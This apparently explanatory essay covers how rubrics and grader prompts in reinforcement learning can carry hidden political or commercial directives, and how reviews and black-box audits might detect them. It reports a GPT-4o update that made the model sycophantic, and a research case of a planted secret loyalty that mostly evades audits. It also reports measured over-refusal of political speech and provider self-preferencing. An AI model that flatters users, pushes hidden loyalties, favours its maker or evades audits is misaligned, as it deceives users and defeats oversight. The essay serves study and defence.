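# Detecting Hidden Value Directives in AI Training by Reviewing Grader Prompts and Reward Criteria

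## How graders and rubrics shape a language model

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train these models partly on scores. The model answers a question, a grader (another model or a person) scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Whoever writes the rubric influences what the finished model tells its users, and someone with access to it could add a line that favours a party, a product or a person. Such a line would be a value directive, a deliberate instruction or incentive in training that serves a political, commercial or personal interest. Since the criteria are in ordinary language, an obvious safeguard is to have someone read them. How much that person would learn depends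 first on how the scores are produced and how they change the model.

### Three stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. The developer runs the model over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gradually adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to better predict each next token. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its larger recent model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens of text (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). After pretraining, a model can continue almost any document, but it has no settled habit of answering questions.

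In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example conversations, some written by people and some by other models, and trains the model to imitate the replies.

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes its own answers instead of copying examples, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check, such as running the code's tests. No such check exists for advice on a medical worry or a comparison of two products, so someone has to state what a good answer looks like.

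Developers train models in different ways, which affects what a reviewer needs to inspect. DeepSeek put more than ten specialist models through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then trained a single model to match their outputs. Any rubric therefore shaped the specialists directly and the released model indirectly. A reviewer who asked only for the criteria used to score the released model could get a truthful reply that left out the rubrics used on the specialists.

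System prompts and model specs are easy to confuse with training criteria. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation once the model is in use. It does not change the model's parameters, and the developer can revise it quickly. A model spec is a published document that states how the developer intends its models to behave. The rubric determined how answers were scored, so a reviewer can compare it with the spec and look for lines in the rubric that the spec does not account for.

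### The loop of answer, score and update

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment at Scale AI that shows the full loop. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and about 20,000 medical questions, with a similar set for science. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer against a rubric specific to that question. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then shifted the first model's parameters towards the higher-scoring answers, and the cycle repeated.

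On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models whose grader had only rated answers from 1 to 10. Training with one generic rubric for all questions worked less well than training with a separate rubric for each question. This is experimental evidence that the wording of criteria affects the trained model, though the criteria here concerned medicine and science and were not designed to serve a hidden interest.

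The word "relative" in the algorithm's name refers to comparisons within a group of answers. *AgentOmnia* (2026) explains that methods of this family learn from these comparisons and ignore the absolute level of the scores. If a scoring change ranks a worse answer above a better one, training reinforces the worse answer.

### Reward models and written rubrics

The older method for questions without a checkable answer is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and the developer trains a reward model on those choices to score new answers. Gunjal and colleagues note that such models tend to rely on length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases. A reward model's preferences are spread across its parameters and are not written down anywhere.

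The instructions to the annotators are a partial exception, because they can be read even when the scores come from people. Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* describes how developers write manuals of preferred ethical stances for human reviewers or AI systems to apply. It cites a Business Insider investigation which found that Elon Musk's xAI had told the human "tutors" of its Grok chatbot to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". But once a reward model is trained on the annotators' choices, nothing in the model shows which instruction produced which preference.

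An AI grader works from a grader prompt, the full text of the instructions, rubric and any examples that it receives with each answer. *Open Rubric System* (2026) contrasts an "opaque scalar function", meaning the reward model's bare number, with "inspectable, editable principles". Because the principles are editable, a dishonest engineer can slant a criterion as quickly as an honest one can correct it, which may take only a minute.

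*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) includes a real grader prompt. It instructs the grader to decide whether one criterion holds for the record of an AI agent's actions, and to disregard any guess about whether the agent succeeded overall. The grader must return "satisfied", "violated" or "not_applicable" with a one-sentence reason and, for a violation, a verbatim quotation of the offending step. These instructions are clear, but software fills in the criterion for each case, so a reviewer who saw only the template would know how the grader reports its verdict but not which behavior earns a favorable one.

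Reading the criteria also does not reveal the tendencies of the grader, which is itself a language model. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), reports that graders favoured answers from their own model family and marked wrong answers as satisfying objective criteria at rates of up to 50%. These results bear directly on commercial slant, and they could occur even with a faultless rubric. A reviewer can learn from the rubric what the grader was asked to reward, but finding out how closely the scores follow it requires measurement.

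### Scoring an answer

Suppose a rubric has several criteria, each with a weight w for its importance, and the grader gives an answer a score s between 0 and 1 on each. The total is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

or, in words, the sum of weight times criterion score. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give this as the basic form of a rubric reward, and Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, call adding up the points of satisfied criteria "a common approach". Details differ. Gunjal and colleagues divide the total by the sum of the weights, so that questions with long and short rubrics are comparable, and let each criterion score only 0 or 1. The grader in *DR Tulu* (2025) can also give 0.5.

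Suppose a charity asks a model which cloud service to use, and the model's developer sells one. The rubric weights accuracy at 5, completeness at 3 and clarity at 2. One answer explains how to choose (price, discounts for charities, where the data will be stored) and names no product. The other recommends the developer's own service and is slightly less complete. Someone then adds a fourth criterion, "mentions our services where relevant", at weight 1.

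| | Neutral answer | Answer recommending the developer's product |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (5) | 0.9 → 4.5 | 0.9 → 4.5 |
| Completeness (3) | 0.8 → 2.4 | 0.7 → 2.1 |
| Clarity (2) | 0.8 → 1.6 | 0.8 → 1.6 |
| Total under the original rubric | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| "Mentions our services where relevant" (1) | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1.0 |
| Total with the added line | 8.5 | 9.2 |

Training favours the neutral answer under the original rubric and the recommendation once the line is added. Dividing by the total weight gives the neutral answer 0.85 against 0.82 before the addition and about 0.77 against 0.84 after it, so the order still reverses. The added line holds only one eleventh of the total weight, and any weight above 0.3 would have been enough, because the two answers' weighted totals differed by 0.3 under the original rubric. The scores of 16 answers from the same model to the same question will often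 be close, so a small weight can change which answer training favours.

The line gives the point for any mention of the developer's service, regardless of what else the answer says. If the neutral answer had listed the service among several others, it would have earned the point too and stayed ahead, 9.5 to 9.2. So the immediate effect of this wording is to make the model name the service more often. It favors outright recommendations only when the competing answers don't mention the service.

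A model probably learns easily to name a product when its grader rewards that. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on 402 prompts, with an average of 7.44 criteria each. The model improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, and still failed some on content and facts. Naming a product is closer to phrasing than to getting facts right. The run did not test product mentions, so the claim that they are easy to learn is only an inference from its results.

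On a question where no product is relevant, the added line does nothing. Say the charity asks how to word a thank-you letter to a donor, and two answers score 8.4 and 7.9. Neither mentions a cloud service. If the grader gives both 0 on the new criterion, the totals stay as they were. If it treats the criterion as met by default, both gain a point and stand at 9.4 and 8.9. The gap is 0.5 either way, because a constant added to every answer in a group cancels when the algorithm compares them:

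(Sₐ + c) − (S_b + c) = Sₐ − S_b

Dividing by the larger total weight shrinks every gap by the same factor, here from 0.050 to about 0.045. GRPO also removes this shrinkage when it rescales scores by their spread within the group. The edit doesn't change the order of the answers or, therefore, the direction of training.

All this assumes that the grader applies "where relevant" strictly. A lax grader might award the point to a thank-you letter that plugs the storage service, and the slant would then spread to unrelated questions. The wording lets the grader decide what counts as relevant, so a reviewer cannot tell from reading it how strict the grader will be.

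Some rubric methods do not add up weighted scores for each line. In one version of their experiment, Gunjal and colleagues gave the grader the whole rubric, with labels such as "Essential" and "Optional" instead of numbers, and asked for a single overall rating. That version gave the strongest results overall. They consider the explicit sum easier to interpret but brittle, so a developer who wants the best performance has some reason to choose the single rating, even though nobody can calculate how much an extra line affects it.

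### How common rubric-based training is

In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues called rubrics "underexplored" as a reward signal for this kind of training. About a year later, Shan and Shao listed four production model families whose technical reports describe rubric-like criteria in training: Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers at Meta also describe rubrics moving from evaluation into training, and say that they often lack coverage or reward the wrong direction.

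DeepSeek went furthest, replacing conventional reward models on hard-to-check tasks with rubric-guided data and what it calls a generative reward model. This is an AI grader, and in DeepSeek's design the model being trained does the grading. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a mixture of fixed rules, learned reward models and AI graders, so even a complete set of its rubrics would cover only part of what shaped the model.

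The evidence is limited. All four model families on the list come from Chinese developers that release their models' weights, and Shan and Shao describe the practices as "often only partially documented". The list does not cover OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Developers do use rubrics in production training, but Shan and Shao give no figure for how much of any model's training relies on them. They also warn that rubrics can turn political or institutional biases into criteria that people then treat as objective standards, though they raise this as an ethical concern and report no experiment on it.

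### What a reviewer could ask for

A developer that trains this way holds several kinds of record, and each would show a reviewer something different.

- Grader prompts, with the blanks filled in, and the name and version of the grader. Shan and Shao point out that when the grader is itself being updated, a criterion can keep its wording while the scores it yields drift.
- Rubrics, including those that a model wrote. In the Scale AI experiment GPT-4o wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions, which comes to somewhere between 140,000 and 400,000 lines. No person will read all of that closely.
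- Weights, both inside the rubric and outside it. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by 0.5, then adds separate rewards for format, citations and search at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1.
- Examples in the grader prompt. If a sample answer praising one firm carries the top mark, a grader may well take the hint without any criterion to that effect.
- Edit history: who changed which line, and when. Some systems rewrite their own criteria as training proceeds. Shan and Shao cite one in which "Ensure mathematical accuracy" turned into "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48". Against that much legitimate churn, one added line about "our services" is hard to notice unless the record separates human edits from automatic ones.
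- Score logs, criterion by criterion, with the grader's reasons. Chen and colleagues describe a system that locks each rubric into a versioned bundle and makes the grader cite evidence for every score. In the charity's case the log would show the recommendation overtaking the neutral answer on a single criterion, provided the reviewer pulled the entries for questions about cloud services and did not sample at random.

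## What counts as a deliberately inserted value directive

A developer's rubric might include the line "mentions our services where relevant" because the company decided on it and announced it, because the company decided on it without telling anyone outside, or because one engineer added it without asking. The model would learn the same habit in each case, since the training algorithm responds only to the scores, but most people would judge the three cases very differently. A model can also come to favour its maker's products without any such line in the rubric or elsewhere. Four questions help tell these situations apart.

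1. Whom does it favour? A value directive needs a principal, the person or body whose interest it serves, such as a party, a company, a government or a chief executive. "Answer in plain English" has none.
2. Did someone intend that effect? Intending the edit is not enough. An engineer who raises the weight on brevity wants shorter answers, and if short answers happen to flatter one party, nobody has written a directive.
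3. Did the developer disclose it, somewhere the model's users could find it?
4. Did the organisation authorise it, through whatever process it uses for changes of that kind?

A directive exists if someone intended it to serve a particular principal. Disclosure and authorisation affect whether anyone has been wronged, not whether the directive exists. A directive that the developer approved and published isn't hidden, though it may be a bad idea.

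### Kinds of directive

The principal is a party, government or ideology in a political slant, and the developer or a business partner in commercial self-preferencing. An "insider edit" is defined by who made the change and whose permission they lacked, so it can overlap with either category. For example, an engineer acting alone could insert a political slant or a promotion of a friend's company.

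In *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) classify deliberate tampering by how the finished model behaves. Systematic ideological bias is a consistent slant, for instance towards the Chinese Communist Party. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears, such as a particular phrase. A model with a secret loyalty schemes to advance its principal's interests in every situation, without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider ideological bias the least worrying, because an evaluator can find it by repeatedly asking about politics. They consider secret loyalty the most serious long-term threat, although they judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency for it.

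On their account, the same poisoned data may produce either a backdoor or a secret loyalty, depending mostly on how capable the model is. If that also holds for rubrics, a line that gives one model a verbal habit might give a more capable successor something closer to a goal. Their account is a conjecture about data, however, and does not cover grading criteria.

The cloud-service line doesn't fit this taxonomy well because the consistent slant it produces is commercial. Banerjee and Aarne concentrate on attackers such as foreign states, disloyal staff and terrorist groups, and set aside financially motivated criminals because ransomware pays better. That is sensible for outsiders, but a developer that favours its own products doesn't need to break in and may earn something from every recommendation.

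Banerjee and Aarne's discussion of executives is more useful here, because it complicates the question of authorisation. A chief executive can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. If the person who approves a change is also the person it serves, the approval means little. An organisation has meaningfully authorised such a change only if somebody independent of that person could have refused it. They also point out that news networks and social media platforms already require staff to follow a set line, and that even there the boundary between "editorial standards" and "enforced loyalty" is unclear.

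The person who benefits from a change may not be the person who made it. In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, found that it had an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The instruction served Musk, who owns xAI, but the company's chief engineer blamed one employee, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). A review of training rubrics would not have found the instruction, because it was given to the deployed chatbot. Users learned of it from Grok itself, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, an article about a second such incident in May 2025.

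### Slant that nobody intended

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

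The arithmetic is the same as for the cloud-service line. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. On the primary signal alone, training favours the frank answer. If the developer adds user approval at a weight of 0.5, the frank answer totals 1.05 and the flattering one 1.15. Any weight above 0.25 would reverse the order. (These numbers are invented; OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

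OpenAI authorised the update and may have stood to benefit from it, since people who enjoy a chatbot probably use it more. The company released it because trial users liked it, even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI did not intend to make the model sycophantic. Its Model Spec discourages sycophancy, and it began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This evidence comes from OpenAI itself, but the quick withdrawal is consistent with it.

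The GPT-4o update was an accident, not a value directive, but it could have become one without any further edit. If OpenAI had learned what the new signal did and kept it because flattered users came back more often, the same weight would have been deliberate. A reviewer who reads only the current settings cannot tell an accidental weight from a deliberate one. The discussion around the decision, and what the company did once it knew, would be better evidence.

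Some slants enter a model during pretraining, before any reward signal is applied. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced one such slant in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, May 2026). They searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, and found that 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That was about 41 times the figure for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

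They then tested whether such text changes a model by continuing the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, on state-coordinated news. With as few as 6,400 documents, the altered model gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80% of the time when they compared it with the original in Chinese. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* describes asking an open model in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. Before the extra training, the model answered that it was, and afterwards it answered that China was a democratic country. The researchers advise caution about this result because recently added documents influence a model more than older ones do.

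The evidence on commercial models is less direct, since outsiders cannot retrain them. Nine annotators compared replies to the same questions about China in the two languages, without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese one more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also favoured the government more in the local language where the press was less free. This is a correlation, but together with the retraining experiment it makes the proposed mechanism fairly convincing.

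The Chinese government is the obvious principal here, and it controls its press on purpose. But the researchers say they have no evidence of any government trying to influence language models this way, and that states may have shaped the training data "inadvertently". They do expect governments to try in future. If a government began publishing articles to get them into training sets, it would be deliberately trying to slant the model, but the developer's rubrics and grader prompts would contain no sign of it.

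### Slant with an unknown cause

Outsiders usually see a model's behaviour without an experiment to explain it. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models from six companies in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Its researchers' requests included protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 34% of such requests about the five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), compared with 14% for Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US.

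ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, would write a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one against the Thai king. The researchers sent their questions in English from an Australian address and switched off the cloud hosts' optional content filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves rather than from a local restriction or a separate filter.

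A refusal that cites a rule does not show that anyone wrote the rule. Google's Gemini 3 Pro responded that it could not produce content that violated lèse-majesté laws, which prohibit insulting a monarch. Other models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the flyer when the leader was Trump. The Oversight Board could find no such policies, and warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is not reliable.

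The Board says it cannot determine the cause, and lists biases in the training data, the interaction of different training methods, deliberate restrictions, or some mixture. A separate deal with each government seems unlikely, because the five governments have little in common politically and the pattern appeared in an average over models from competing companies. General caution would explain it more simply. When the models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, they often cited the legal risk and the danger to the user, and seldom praised the government. But they gave that advice in reply to different questions, so it is only a hint about the flyers. A broad instruction to respect local law would also fit, and several of these companies do tell their users to obey it. The Board had only the models' answers, but if a developer rewarded its model for such caution, the grader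 prompts might show it.

Commercial self-preferencing raises the same difficulty, and here researchers have a way to remove part of it. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, gave models programming tasks that several companies' services could handle equally well. In one task, about passing messages between programs, every model wrote code for Google's cloud except Amazon's models, which wrote it for Amazon's. The Google models' choice is no evidence of favouritism, because models with no stake in Google made it too. Amazon's stands out. The researchers therefore subtract a baseline:

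bias = p(model) − p(controls)

The bias is the rate at which a model picks its own maker's services minus the rate at which three control models, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, pick those services on the same task. If a company's model chose the company's services 70% of the time and the controls chose them 60% of the time, the bias would be 10 percentage points.

Six of the ten affiliated models showed a statistically significant preference for their own side, by up to 18.8 points. When models worked as agents, building a project of ten files step by step, the largest gap was 39.2 points. An early choice also tended to stick. In the strongest case, after a model had picked its maker's service for the first file, the maker's services accounted for 90.3% of the choices in later files that had no technical need for them. ("Maker" is loose for OpenAI, whose models the study pairs with Microsoft's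 services because of the two companies' partnership.)

The subtraction removes the effects of causes that all models share, such as one service being more popular or having better documentation. It does not remove the effects of causes particular to one developer. A company may train on more of its own manuals and code than its rivals do. Its grader may prefer answers from its own model family, a tendency that Chen and colleagues report in their survey. Or someone may have added a line to the rubric. Catal and colleagues measure a preference and do not claim that anyone planned it. A reviewer can use their figures to decide which developers' criteria to examine more closely, but the figures would be a poor basis for an accusation.

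### Directives stated openly

The intention is much clearer in xAI's guide for its human tutors. The instruction to look for "woke ideology" works against one side of politics, which fits Musk's stated views. It was in documents xAI gave to new tutors, so the company had presumably authorised it. The public learned of it only from Business Insider's report, which Musk Watch dates to February 2025.

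On the reported evidence, xAI's instruction about "woke ideology" was an authorised and undisclosed value directive. A guide that aimed only at balance would presumably have named right-wing slants as well. In xAI's defence, Snoswell reports that the same documents said Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", and should not claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. If the model had already picked up a left-wing slant in pretraining, an instruction to watch for it might bring the model closer to the centre. The tutors also had instructions about racism and antisemitism, which express a value without favouring a political party.

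The guide's existence doesn't show how much it changed Grok. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that Grok's answers on X moved to the right over time through adjustments that sometimes followed Musk's complaints.

Snoswell argues that Musk's approach is in one way more honest than his competitors', since his public statements let anyone trace Grok's leanings to him, and in another way less honest, since he advertises the model as "truth-seeking". The first point is weaker than it seems, because knowing an owner's politics is different from knowing what the graders are told to reward. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, including one that told the model to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Outsiders can read that instruction and object to it, but they couldn't do the same with the tutor guide until it leaked.

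Secrecy also matters in law and regulation. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that train models to distort factual answers "surreptitiously" for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers that worry speculative but sees a real problem in the refusals that the Oversight Board measured. Those refusals may not come from a deliberate decision, whereas the Commission's proposal is about companies that knowingly slant a model.

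The law on agents, such as brokers who act for a client, offers an older parallel. A human agent may not profit secretly from the client's business. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers an AI agent whose platform has instructed it to favour certain sellers even when they cost more. Unlike a human agent, this AI agent "seems to be allowed to gain benefits in secret". The example concerns instructions at the time of use, but the client would be no better off if the platform had trained the preference in.

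Openness makes a directive easier to accept because people can respond to it. If the cloud company announced that its model may suggest its own storage service when someone asks about hosting, the charity could discount the advice, ask for a comparison or use another model. But the announcement has to be specific, because a promise to be "helpful about our products" would cover almost any line in a rubric. A reasonable test is whether someone who had read only the public statement could have predicted the line. A reviewer can apply this test without settling what political neutrality is, which Banerjee and Aarne describe as contested. Publishing a directive does not always make it acceptable, since a company could openly announce that its model will mislead voters.

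## What testing the finished model can and cannot reveal

Few outsiders see a developer's rubrics, but anyone with an account can question the finished model. Researchers call this black-box testing. The tester sends inputs and reads outputs without seeing the model's parameters or how the developer trained it. Black-box testing works fairly well on slants that affect most of what a model writes about politics, but it doesn't expose value directives reliably enough to replace reading the criteria.

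### Slants that show in ordinary answers

In 2025 the New York Times reconstructed how Grok's politics had changed. According to The Decoder, reporters asked Grok 41 questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. One question asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok would not answer "without neutral statistics". After xAI told it in July to be "politically incorrect", it replied that the left was associated with more violent incidents in the data. By 11 July its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, though it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A version for businesses, which runs without these prompts, was about as neutral as ChatGPT or Gemini.

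The reporters varied only the system prompt, so their results are not evidence about training. The results do suggest that a few dozen questions are enough to detect a slant this broad, whatever its cause.

Testers can use a developer's own published rules as the standard instead of defining neutrality themselves. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) split three sets of rules (OpenAI's model spec, Anthropic's constitution for Claude and an older Google document for a chatbot called Sparrow) into 118 statements. They generated 20 test prompts for each statement, 2,360 in all, and gave them to 16 models from six developers. A judge model then decided whether each answer complied. When a developer's own model both answered the prompts and judged the answers, Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64, where 1 means every answer complied.

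OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on the company's spec but did worse on the statement about avoiding political manipulation, which bears directly on value directives. This is a weak reason to look closer, because each statement has only 20 prompts and a single answer moves its score by five points. The researchers also chose prompts that ranged from easy to hard, so the scores don't estimate how often a model breaks its rules in everyday use. The judges also sometimes read the spec too literally. They marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR because the spec asks for a disclaimer and generic advice in an emergency.

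A judge model from the same company might also overlook faults it shares with the model under test. That seems to have mattered little here, since averaging over judges from three companies gave similar scores. The larger problem is that the test only checks what the rules cover. If the cloud company's spec doesn't mention product recommendations, a model that promotes the company's storage service at every opportunity could still score 100%.

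In both the Grok tests and SpecEval, researchers sent questions through a programming interface, which differs from what ordinary users get. ChatGPT, for instance, can draw on a person's earlier conversations, a feature called memory. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) that compared answers with and without memory. Just before the US midterm elections of November 2026, CITP recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension put the same political questions to each person's own account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing whether memory was on. CITP repeated the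 exercise with 167 users about a week after the vote.

| | Before the vote (31 October to 3 November) | After the vote (11 to 14 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 160 | 167 |
| Voting-advice answers that picked a candidate | 2 of 576 | 34 of 616 |
| Extra difference in slant between memory on and memory off | 0.12 SD (p < .001) | 0.16 SD (p < .001) |
| Shift towards the user's own party with memory on | 0.10 SD (p < .05) | 0.08 SD (p = .07) |

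SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers' ratings spread. ChatGPT's answers vary even under the same setting, so the "extra" difference is what remains after subtracting that variation. The effects are small. The 0.12 SD before the vote is about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, which no reader would notice in a single answer. CITP could detect it because each user served as their own comparison. The shift towards the user's party after the vote is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and CITP calls both sets of results preliminary.

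The jump in outright recommendations, from about 0.3% of voting-advice answers to 5.5%, is much easier to see. Most of those recommendations were for Democrats. Memory made no difference, with 17 of the 34 coming from each setting.

These results broadly support Banerjee and Aarne's view that systematic ideological bias is relatively easy to detect. They think the main obstacle is institutional, because the US government needs staff who can run such evaluations and rules that make agencies ask for them before buying a model. They think removing a bias is harder, because developers can rarely trace it to particular training examples, and further training may suppress the obvious signs but leave subtler ones. They are far less optimistic about detecting other kinds of tampering, and expect black-box tests to miss most backdoors and secret loyalties.

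### How many questions a narrow directive takes

The Grok and ChatGPT tests had an easy target, because every question was political and any slant had a chance to show in every answer. A directive may apply to far fewer questions than that. Let f be the share of a tester's questions that trigger the directive, d the chance that a triggered answer shows it, and n the number of questions. One question exposes the directive with probability f·d, so the chance that at least one of n questions does so is

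P = 1 − (1 − f·d)ⁿ

If one question in five triggers a party slant, and the slant shows in one in five of those answers (f = 0.2, d = 0.2), a tester who asks 100 questions has a 98% chance of getting at least one slanted answer. If only one question in a thousand triggers a directive, but the directive shows in 70% of those answers (f = 0.001, d = 0.7), 1,000 questions give a 50% chance of seeing it and 5,000 give a 97% chance. A 95% chance takes about 3/(f·d) questions, which is 75 in the first case and about 4,300 in the second. If one question in a million triggers the directive, with the same d, it takes more than four million.

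Testers do much better when they know where to look. A tester who suspects the cloud company of promoting its own storage will ask only about storage. If every such question triggers the directive, f is 1, and with d at 0.7 three questions give a 97% chance of detecting it. A good suspicion can replace thousands of questions, and the grader prompts are one possible source.

The formula assumes that the tester draws questions at random and that some of them could trigger the directive. If the directive applies only to Portuguese speakers who mention a particular bank, and the tester writes in English, f is zero and no number of questions will reveal it. Repeating a question gives the directive more chances to show only if that question triggers it.

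The formula gives P, the chance that a telltale answer appears, but leaves out whether the tester will recognise it. One reply urging a user to commit violence for a politician is enough to expose a slanted model. A recommendation for the maker's storage service is harder to judge, because an unslanted model would sometimes recommend it too, so the tester has to compare rates. Suppose an unslanted model names the service in 20% of answers about storage and a slanted one in 30%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference), telling them apart takes about 290 answers from each model. If the tester asks random questions and only one in a thousand concerns storage, that means asking each model about 290,000 questions.

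### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with a narrow directive of the violent kind and then tried to detect it. They used Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-Instruct in sizes of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained each model to encourage extreme and harmful acts when a user held extreme views and the acts would help one politician. In other conversations, the models behaved like ordinary assistants. In new test conversations that met the condition, the behaviour appeared about 70% of the time at every size, the source of the 0.7 in the example above. When the conversation concerned a different politician, it appeared at most 1% of the time.

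The two researchers then audited the models at five levels of knowledge, using the same five black-box techniques at each level. They asked the model directly about its loyalties, supplied the opening words of its answer, supplied the opening of what looked like its private notes, had it continue plain text outside the chat format, and let it write the user's messages as well as its own. Each technique had ten prompts, and each model answered every prompt three times, giving 150 answers per model at each level. An AI judge flagged suspicious answers, and the researchers checked each flag by hand. The table gives the share of answers they confirmed as suspicious.

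| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the condition that sets the behaviour off | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the name | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

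I find the third row the most striking, because the auditor knew what sort of user would trigger the behaviour and still did not elicit it.

 Knowing the name mattered more, though even then at most 6% of answers gave the loyalty away.

These percentages are per answer, so they understate what a whole audit would turn up. At level 4, 150 answers contained between five and nine genuine giveaways, depending on the model. Picking them out is difficult. Lamerton and Roger could verify each one because they had planted the behaviour. Their AI judge had a full description of what to look for, yet 35 of the 106 answers it flagged across all the audits were false alarms. An auditor without that description would presumably do worse.

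They also tried Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI agent holds long conversations with a model to draw out bad behaviour. Across 20 conversations per model at each level, Petri's scores for the trained models stayed close to those for untrained ones, which had not been taught to favour anyone, until the agent was told both the politician and the condition. Human readers then found the loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of conversations with the three trained models, from smallest to largest. But they also found loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of conversations with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, perhaps because small models are easy to talk into extreme replies.

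Substituting four other politicians for the one the model was trained to favour helped to separate loyalty from general pliability. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers showed signs of loyalty 4% to 8% of the time for the substitutes, against 18% for the favoured politician. An auditor could in principle run this comparison for every plausible pairing of politician and condition. With 100 names, 50 conditions and 20 conversations per pairing, this would take 100,000 long conversations for one model. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive without some way of narrowing the list.

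The samples were small. With 20 conversations, an observed rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate from 22% to 61%. The largest model was also far smaller than those that leading companies sell. The researchers instilled the loyalty with example conversations, not a rubric. No comparable experiment has planted a directive through a rubric and then audited the model, so applying these results to rubrics is an inference.

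### Screening the training data

Because the loyalty came from example conversations, Lamerton and Roger could also look for it there. They used dataset monitoring, which means screening the training examples for suspicious content, usually with another model. They mixed the planted conversations with ordinary ones in different proportions and drew 100 at random from each mixture. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, without being told about any loyalty.

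| Planted share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

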